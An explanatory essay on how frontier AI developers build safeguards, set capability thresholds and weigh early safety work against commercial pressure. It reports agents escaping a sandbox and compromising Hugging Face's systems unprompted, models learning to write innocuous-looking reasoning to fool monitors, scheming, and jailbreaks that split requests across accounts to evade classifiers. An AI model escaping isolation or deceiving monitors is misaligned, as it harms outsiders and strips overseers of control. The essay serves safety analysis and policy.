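# Building AI Safeguards Before Dangerous Capabilities Arrive, and Whether Business Incentives Favour It

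## What are AI safeguards, and who decides when they are needed?

AI safeguards are measures that reduce the chance or severity of harm from an artificial intelligence model. Some work inside the model, such as training it to refuse to help with a biological weapon. Others work outside it, such as filters on requests and answers, rules about who may use the model, and security for the computers that store it. Safeguards matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

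A frontier developer first trains a model on a vast amount of text and other data. This produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Further training, much of it reinforcement learning, shapes the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the results the developer wants. The developer then tests the model, uses it internally, and sells access to it through an app or an interface that other firms build into their own software. A growing share of the work goes to agents, models that run code and use other tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

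### Where a model can do harm

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or breaking into defended networks unaided. The familiar risk is that a customer asks a released model for such help and gets it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers and testers had focused too much on the point of release. A powerful model puts the public at risk as soon as a company has it, unlike cars and toys, which suit testing before sale because they mainly endanger the buyer.

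Thieves may copy the weights, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Employees may misuse a model that outsiders don't know about. An agent may pursue goals that nobody intended, during internal use or training. METR also pointed out that a company can end the risk from a product or from internal use by stopping that use, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

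An accident in July 2026 showed that merely testing an AI system can harm outsiders. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure the full extent of the risk. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. They then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

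### The kinds of safeguard

In principle, a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its review of safeguards that the same pathogen research that could help an attacker also supports vaccine work, and that a model may reconstruct missing information from the harmless material around it. Developers therefore rely more on the safeguards below.

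Developers create trained refusals by showing a model examples of declining harmful requests and rewarding it for similar answers. This training changes how the model behaves but doesn't remove the underlying capability. Users can sometimes still reach it by cleverly rewording a request (a "jailbreak"), and the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples undid the refusals. If developers train the model to refuse more readily, it starts to turn away ordinary medical questions. When a safeguard blocks a harmless request like this, the mistake is called a false refusal.

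A classifier is a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. The one that Anthropic (2026) describes on its policy page updates its score as the answer appears, so it can cut an answer off midway. But a classifier sees only a small part of what an attacker is doing, so someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking steps, or spreads the steps over several accounts, may get past it. Making it stricter catches more attackers but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

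Access limits determine who may use a model and which of its capabilities they can use. A developer might release a new model to a small group first, or give verified vaccine researchers a version with fewer restrictions on questions about pathogens. These limits depend on checking users' identities and intentions. An attacker who gains access to a trusted account can use the less protected version.

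Monitoring means watching how people or agents use a model and stepping in when something looks wrong. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its models during training and testing. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring therefore often catches harm after it has started, and a capable agent can do a lot in an hour. Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but a model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless.

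Isolation puts an agent in a closed environment, or sandbox, with few permissions and no open internet access. It limits the damage even when other safeguards fail, but only if the agent can't escape the sandbox. After the July accident, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it uses its own strongest models to look for ways out of the sandbox.

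Weight security covers measures against the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic's planned controls include requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, making that access expire, and planting decoy weights to expose intruders. In May 2025, however, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, which it had set for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. A rival or criminal also may not need the weights, because they can train a second model on the first one's answers and reproduce some of its capabilities without its safeguards. OpenAI discusses this technique in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

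Any of these measures can fail, so developers use several together, and the mix changes as a model moves from training to use. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies on isolation and monitoring. Once employees and customers have access, it relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

### Thresholds, and who applies them

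Developers write down in advance when they will add safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are required. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Usually, the company first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the company applies safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Many of the promises are if-then commitments, meaning that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place first.

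By December 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine used capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which they would halt development.

OpenAI has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known threat. One way a model can reach Critical is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

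In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the upper level to Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a model is Critical for cyber security if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule this out. The company paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release. OpenAI had defined the level, run and interpreted the tests, and chosen the response before outsiders came in.

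Developers have a lot of room to interpret whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's earlier thresholds was for models that could automate AI research. In February 2026, the company judged that its newest model had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July, less than three years after the first, and the May revision reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

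Within OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, as OpenAI explained when it revised its framework in 2025. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Outside testers have gained more access since the July accident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first evaluators to work inside the company under its new plan. Depending on the task, they may see unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and discussions among researchers, which is far more than testers see when they try out a finished product. Under the arrangement ITPro describes, they can report what they find but cannot stop a training run or a release.

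The law has started to require frameworks but leaves most of their content to the companies. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. This makes them think at least one tier ahead, though they still define the tiers themselves.

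Anthropic itself thinks the arrangement should change, and writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

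### How a frontier developer earns and spends

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gives the clearest public view of its business. Customers mostly pay for how much they use the models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), so revenue can rise or fall quickly. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure costs were 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and the company made an operating loss of $693 million.

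Anthropic told investors that new model releases drive usage and revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety research uses the same limited computing, cash and skilled staff as work on the next model.

The computing bill is largely fixed in advance. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. One set of contracts, with the rival developer SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to the filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is roughly $100 million a day, due whether or not a new model is ready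 to sell. Older models still earn money during a delay, which offsets some of the expense. But a developer that holds back its best model for a month still pays for that month's computing, and its customers can try a competitor's model in the meantime.

### Two meanings of "safety"

People in this debate use "safety" for two different goals. The first is a model that does what the customer asked, keeps the customer's data private and does not delete the wrong files. The second is a low chance of severe harm to everyone else, including people who have never used the model.

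Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises remarks to Fortune by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. He is right about some safeguards. For example, an agent that stays within its instructions is a better product and is also less likely to break into a stranger's network.

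In other cases, meeting one goal does not meet the other. Customers don't notice when a developer protects its model's weights well. A classifier that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may protect the public but annoy a virologist who pays for the service. A model that obeys every customer is a good product for ordinary customers, but it would also obey a terrorist. Much of the harm covered by the second goal is external, meaning that it falls on outsiders and the company does not pay for it, so a developer can satisfy its customers and still leave the public exposed.

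Is it prudent for a developer to start building safeguards before a dangerous capability exists? And will a profit-seeking company do enough of that work?

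## Why start work on a safeguard before the capability exists?

The argument for starting early has four premises: safeguards take a long time to build, dangerous capabilities can arrive before the safeguards are ready, tests can miss what a model can do, and some of the harm is permanent. Waiting until a dangerous capability appears could save a developer money, and the developer would then know exactly what the safeguard had to stop.

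### The four premises

A safeguard's lead time is the time between starting work on it and having it work in practice. To build a classifier, a developer has to collect examples of dangerous and harmless requests, train the classifier, let testers attack it, and adjust it until it stops blocking too many ordinary customers. Securing model weights usually requires new hardware, new habits for the researchers who use the weights every day, and staff who know how professional spies work. Developers seldom publish lead times, so most figures are guesses.

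The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took five months to design, build and secure a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Zero Energy is only a test, and a safeguard designed around its results would take longer.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into the network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve of its attempts, at a median cost of $168. The ability also appeared abruptly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

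Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out the result's limits. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off and had no human defenders on the network. It had switched off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier way in than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the result is still good evidence about timing, because AISI misjudged how long its own test would last, despite being better placed than almost anyone to judge it.

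Individual forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher recalls predicting that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A model released two and a half months after the one on which the forecast was based could already do tasks of about 12 hours. By March the researcher no longer found the forecast plausible.

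Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) warned that no set of predefined tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, and advised developers to use expert forecasts and unexpected observations as well. Results can also depend on which version of a model is tested. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, even though Anthropic had not released a new model in between. Outsiders face a further delay. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them.

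Some harm is permanent because nobody can recall model weights once they are stolen or published. METR therefore recommends that developers secure the weights of their current models before building stronger ones, and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle.

Models with freely available weights also limit what any one company's safeguards can achieve. The National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, quoted by Help Net Security, said these models trail the best ones by four to six months. He expects them to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Safeguards on Astra can't prevent that, but they can give everyone else a few months to repair their systems. If the safeguards arrive half a year late, almost none of that time is left.

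Starting work on a safeguard early shortens the pause needed when the capability appears. A developer could accept all four premises and still wait, planning to stop work at that point and build the safeguard then, and the UK government's guidance does tell developers to prepare for pauses. But if the safeguard took a year to build, the pause would last a year, during which the company would still owe its computing bills and the weights it had already trained would still be worth stealing.

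### How early is early enough?

When to start work on a safeguard depends on how fast capability grows. METR measures this growth with the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the doubling time describes the trend.

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and a safeguard takes *L* months to build. While the developer builds it, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). For the safeguard to be ready when the model reaches the threshold, work must start when measured capability is at most

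2^(−L/d)

of the threshold. With a 12-month lead time and a 7-month doubling time, capability grows by a factor of about 3.3 during the work, so the developer must start at about 30% of the threshold.

METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 7 months since 2019, but at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. AISI analysed METR's results at a stricter standard, tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and found a doubling time of about 4 months since late 2024. The table gives the latest safe starting point for three lead times.

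| Doubling time | 6-month safeguard | 12-month safeguard | 24-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, since 2019) | 55% of threshold | 30% | 9% |
| 4 months (AISI, from METR's data) | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |

Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold at tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. If the length of task its models can do doubles every 7 months, the developer would need to start when they can do 12-hour tasks. If it doubles every 4 months, work would need to start at 5-hour tasks, and if it doubles every 89 days, at tasks of a little over 2 hours. A model at that level would still look harmless by the developer's own standard.

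The doubling time may also change during the work. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. A team that trusted the first figure would have started work on a 12-month safeguard when models were at 35% of the threshold. At the faster rate, models would have reached the threshold in seven months, five months before the safeguard was ready. The next two models AISI reported on exceeded both trends.

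Growth may speed up further as developers use AI to build AI. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions about the cause because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

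The formula also needs an estimate of models' current capability, which is harder to measure reliably than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of how long people need for the tasks were systematically wrong. If the true horizons are 2.3 times as long as measured and double every four months, a developer has almost five months less than it planned for. The estimates are especially uncertain for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

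In 2023, the UK government suggested guarding against this kind of error with a "buffer" threshold set below the dangerous one. The formula shows how low to set the buffer. If a developer thinks its tests might understate capability by half, it should halve the starting point.

### Task length is only a proxy for danger

The doubling times above come from software and cyber tasks, so a developer can only guess whether they apply to biology. A model that can write software for twelve hours may be no help with a pathogen, and dangerous advice in biology may take a single answer rather than hours of work.

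Even for software, the figures may overstate what models can do in practice. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that models do worse on messy ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He bases this on OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. If he is right about the abilities that matter for safety, developers have more time than the table suggests.

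However, I don't expect office work to be a good guide to cyberattacks. An attacker can try many times, needs to succeed only once, and doesn't have to meet an employer's standards. AISI's figures are more relevant to the danger, though AISI limited the computing power its models could use, which lowered their scores. Its tasks also cover only some of the skills an attack needs.

A developer also can't start work at 30% of a threshold if the threshold is vague. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) collects complaints that developers define their thresholds too loosely. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, about when a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. He proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model would need before it became dangerous. For a cyberattack, these might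 include finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, and moving from one machine to the next. A developer could then start work when a model had some of these skills, without expressing danger as a percentage.

### When is an early start worth the cost?

The formula gives the latest safe date for starting. Whether to start at all depends on the cost, because an early safeguard may turn out to be unnecessary or badly designed. Let *p* be the chance that the safeguard will be needed, *H* the harm it would avert by being ready on time, and *C* the extra cost of starting now. An early start is worthwhile if

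p × H > C.

*H* should cover harm to everyone, including people outside the company, and should allow for the chance that the safeguard fails. A company that counts only its own losses will use a much smaller value for *H*.

Suppose that starting now costs an extra $50 million and that a timely safeguard would avert $500 million of harm. The developer breaks even if the chance of needing the safeguard is 10%. If it thinks the chance is 20%, it expects to avert $100 million of harm and should start, but at 5% it expects to avert only $25 million and should wait.

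The developer may guess the chance wrong. If it guesses 5% and the true chance is 20%, it waits and gives up an expected net benefit of $50 million. If it guesses 20% and the true chance is 5%, it starts and takes an expected net loss of $25 million. Starting too early can waste at most the $50 million it spends, while waiting could cost ten times as much.

The exact probability estimate matters less when the potential harm is larger. If a timely safeguard would avert $5 billion of harm, the developer breaks even at a probability of 1%, so it should start work whether it estimates 5% or 20%. People who disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe can therefore still agree on the next year's work.

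The test becomes useless if the harm is so large that any effort passes. Winter and Bullock come close to this in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that if AI may transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly will justify its cost. That argument can't settle how to spend a limited budget, because almost every proposal would pass. A developer has a fixed number of security engineers, so it should compare projects by the harm each is likely to avert per dollar. It should also count only the harm that an early start would avert. If models with freely available weights will have the same ability five months later, a safeguard on one company's model shouldn't be credited with preventing all the harm from then on.

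### Objections to starting early

*Nobody knows yet what to control.* David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Someone designing safeguards around the language models of 2019 would probably have worked on detecting fake news and thought little about agents breaking out of a test environment.

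Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse, rather than waiting. For a developer, that means starting with small projects that can be redirected. Developers can also study weaker models that already show early forms of the behaviour they worry about, an advantage his dilemma leaves out. The objection is strongest against detailed rules and specialised safeguards developed years ahead.

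*The effort may go to the wrong threat.* This has happened. Pistillo points out that OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, and that within about a year its newer models showed signs of "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals of their own, which the framework did not cover. Engineers who work on the wrong threat have less time for the right one. The cost test already accounts for this, because *p* is the chance that this particular threat will arrive. The objection is therefore a reason for developers to choose early projects carefully, but it doesn't show that they can safely delay work on the right threat.

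Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, people should not take a step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that this principle forbids every course of action, including inaction, because every option carries risks. Banning a new medicine protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. AI safeguards carry risks too. A classifier that blocks questions about viruses may delay a vaccine, and a developer that withholds a model skilled at finding software flaws withholds it from defenders as well as attackers.

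Sunstein's argument refutes the strong precautionary principle, but the case for early work doesn't depend on that principle, because the cost test counts the harms of acting early as well as the harms of waiting. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophic risks: people may take special care to avoid the worst outcomes, as long as they consider the costs of that care and the new risks it creates.

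A developer can also build a safeguard without switching it on, for example by training a classifier and leaving it off until tests show that it is needed. Until then the company pays for staff and computing, but the classifier doesn't wrongly refuse virologists' requests. Winter and Bullock propose something similar for governments, which they want to build the capacity to regulate before deciding whether to use it. They reject the precautionary principle, partly because strict rules could push AI development into countries with less oversight. A safeguard that has never been tested with real users will probably have faults, though, so a developer should try it on a small share of traffic before switching it on for everyone.

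*Early alarms damage credibility.* The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had announced their own copy of the full model. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and people who doubt warnings about AI still bring up GPT-2.

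OpenAI exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, but its decision to release the model in stages looks more reasonable. OpenAI presented the staged release as an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and delayed the full model by only nine months. Weights can't be recalled, so it made sense to publish the small version first and watch what people did with it. We also can't learn much from the lack of a disaster about whether the caution was reasonable, because a precaution against a danger with a 5% chance of happening will look unnecessary 95% of the time.

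Critics are right that after enough false alarms, people ignore the true one. But that damage comes from public claims about danger, and most early work on safeguards doesn't require any. A company can improve the security of its model weights without announcing that its next model is dangerous. When it does speak publicly, it can publish the test results behind its concern and say what evidence would reduce that concern.

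*Safety techniques can speed up capability.* The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this technique, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. A developer that builds better methods of control may therefore cause the dangerous capability to arrive sooner.

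The timing formula suggests how to treat safeguard work that also speeds up capabilities. If a project makes a safeguard ready six months earlier but brings the capability threshold forward by two, the developer gains four months. If it brings the threshold forward by eight, the developer loses two months, and the project belongs in the capability budget. A company that profits from capability will find it hard to make this estimate honestly. The problem hardly arises for some safeguards, such as better security for model weights, because they don't make a model more capable.

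One objection to starting early is that better AI will build the safeguard faster later. This has some force. In METR's polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates are informal and probably too high, but if AI cuts a safeguard's lead time from twelve months to three, a developer can start nine months later.

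The same AI also speeds up work on capability. Because the formula depends only on the ratio of *L* to *d*, a tool that makes both kinds of work twice as fast leaves the starting point unchanged. Parts of the lead time are also hard to shorten, because a company still has to install hardware, hire people it can trust, and learn how real attackers behave. AISI's leaders warned in their November letter that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. A developer that plans to hand its safety work to AI first needs a way to check that work, which is itself a safeguard with a lead time.

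### Which work should start first

The best safeguards to start early are those that would help against many threats. Weight security is the clearest example, because it takes a long time to put in place and is useful whether the model's most dangerous skill turns out to be biology, hacking or something nobody has listed. Monitoring is similar, since staff can extend it to new kinds of misbehaviour as people discover them. Methods for testing models also keep much of their value after a particular test stops being useful. Models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, but AISI still has the staff and methods that produced it and plans to run further tests on other companies' models.

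A safeguard that works against several threats is easier to justify building early, because it is more likely to be needed. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who breaks even at a 10% chance of needing the safeguard, faces five independent threats, each with a 5% chance of arriving. A safeguard against only one of them falls short of the break-even point, but one that works equally well against all five has about a 23% chance of being needed, which is well above it. Real threats are not independent, because the same advance in AI may bring several at once. That lowers the chance that at least one will arrive, but raises the harm if several arrive together.

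Other safeguards depend on a specific forecast being right. A classifier trained to recognise questions about one family of viruses is of little use if the danger comes from another, and a sandbox designed for today's agents may not contain next year's. Developers can often build these narrower safeguards faster once they have the data, staff and test methods, so they lose less by waiting until a precursor of the dangerous capability appears. But they have to keep testing for that precursor, including on unreleased models.

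## Have safeguards been ready when the capabilities came?

Frontier developers have promised since 2023 to have safeguards working before dangerous capabilities arrive. By late 2026 they had a track record in four areas: biology, cyber security, agent isolation and model weight security. "Ready" means something different in each. A classifier that blocks weapons advice has to work before customers get the model, a sandbox for agents before the first test, and weight security from the day the weights exist.

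### How an if-then commitment works

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out the method that most safety frameworks follow. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and has a conflict of interest, because he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

His main example is a model that could advise an attacker on making a chemical or biological weapon. The attacker has a college education but no relevant expertise, and can spend perhaps $50,000 and six months. If the model would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of causing a catastrophe, the developer has to meet two conditions. It may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and it may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't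 meet both conditions should not keep the model.

Someone who thinks such a model is decades away can still support the promise, because they expect it to require little more than the tests. The promise also gives a company's security and safety teams a deadline to plan around.

It is hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. Researchers cannot run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to make and release a weapon with a model's help. They can have novices practise similar laboratory work on a harmless organism, but such studies are slow and expensive. In 2024, companies mostly ran tests that were much easier to run, such as asking the model questions about biology.

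Developers use these easy tests as early warnings. A model that can't answer the questions almost certainly can't coach a novice through the real work, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to, because the work takes more than knowing the answers. As models improve, they pass every easy test, and the developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. It then has to wait for a better study, hold the model back, or switch on the safeguards as though the model had crossed it.

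Written policies leave companies some discretion. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, allowed the company to respond to a warning either by pausing or adding other measures, such as more precise tests. METR found that eleven of the twelve policies published by December 2025 covered weight security, and nine gave conditions for halting a release. Only seven said the company would try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and a company that doesn't try hard to do so may miss a warning.

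### Biology

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary safeguards (ASL-2). The company's tests put the model well below the CBRN-3 threshold, at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But scores on tasks related to biological weapons were rising. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to put stronger safeguards (ASL-3) on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before they became compulsory and time to find their faults.

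Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring them, though it had not concluded that it had. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried.

The work had begun before the first of those two launches, which were three months apart. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers in 2024 and published research on them in January 2025. The three months between the launches mostly went on turning a working prototype into a product, so a developer that allowed only three months for its next safeguard would start far too late.

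The classifiers target "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably and repeatedly get round a model's safeguards. Making a biological weapon takes many steps over a long period, so a single forbidden answer doesn't help an attacker much. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested an early version against 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

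Independent testing also found stronger safeguards in a newer model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. AISI still got past the safeguards on every system it tested, and seven hours would not deter a skilled and patient group.

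The safeguards of May 2025 also had gaps. Although the threshold covered four types of weapon, Anthropic's classifiers covered only biological weapons at first. Outside testers had found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and the company said it had found effective remedies. Some of its monitors checked conversations only afterwards, so they couldn't stop the model from answering. Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

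OpenAI took a similar step two months later. According to METR, OpenAI had found early in 2025 that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer, as having High capability in biology and turned on the safeguards for that level. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

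*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, gives the best evidence on whether novices could have used the models of that time to do harm. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. One group had AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (roughly five people).

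So few people finished that the comparison can't show whether AI helped or hindered. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With the tasks pooled, participants with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not turn novices into competent virologists, but they may have doubled a novice's chance of completing a task. The trial also studied volunteers over one summer, so its results may not apply to a committed attacker with six months and a budget.

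On this evidence, both companies probably switched on their safeguards before they strictly needed to. But the trial's results came out in February 2026, nine months after the launch of Opus 4. A company that had waited for the results before switching on its safeguards would have released several stronger models by then, none of which the trial had tested.

Anthropic has since replaced its thresholds. The new CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that the model had not reached CB-2. For CB-1, the company keeps safeguards on its strongest models rather than relying on the models being too weak to help.

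The finding of significant help for a well-resourced group does not show that a novice would get the same help, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Even so, the finding is more serious than anything Anthropic could report in May 2025. By the time it came, the company had been running classifiers on customers' traffic for a year.

That year may also have made the classifiers less disruptive. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said its updated September 2026 models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. Outsiders can't tell from that figure alone whether the safeguards had become more precise or more lenient.

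### Cyber security

Developers used the same method for cyber security but had less time. OpenAI's High level covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In December 2025 the company said it was planning as though each new model might reach that level. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High, which the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again presents as a precaution.

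On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber security, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and it began releasing the model two days later. It had declared a model High less than seven months before the Critical rating. If OpenAI had started work on the day of the High rating on a safeguard that takes 12 months to prepare, it would have finished about five months after Astra's release.

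Anthropic faced the problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In AISI's tests, it became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to large technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

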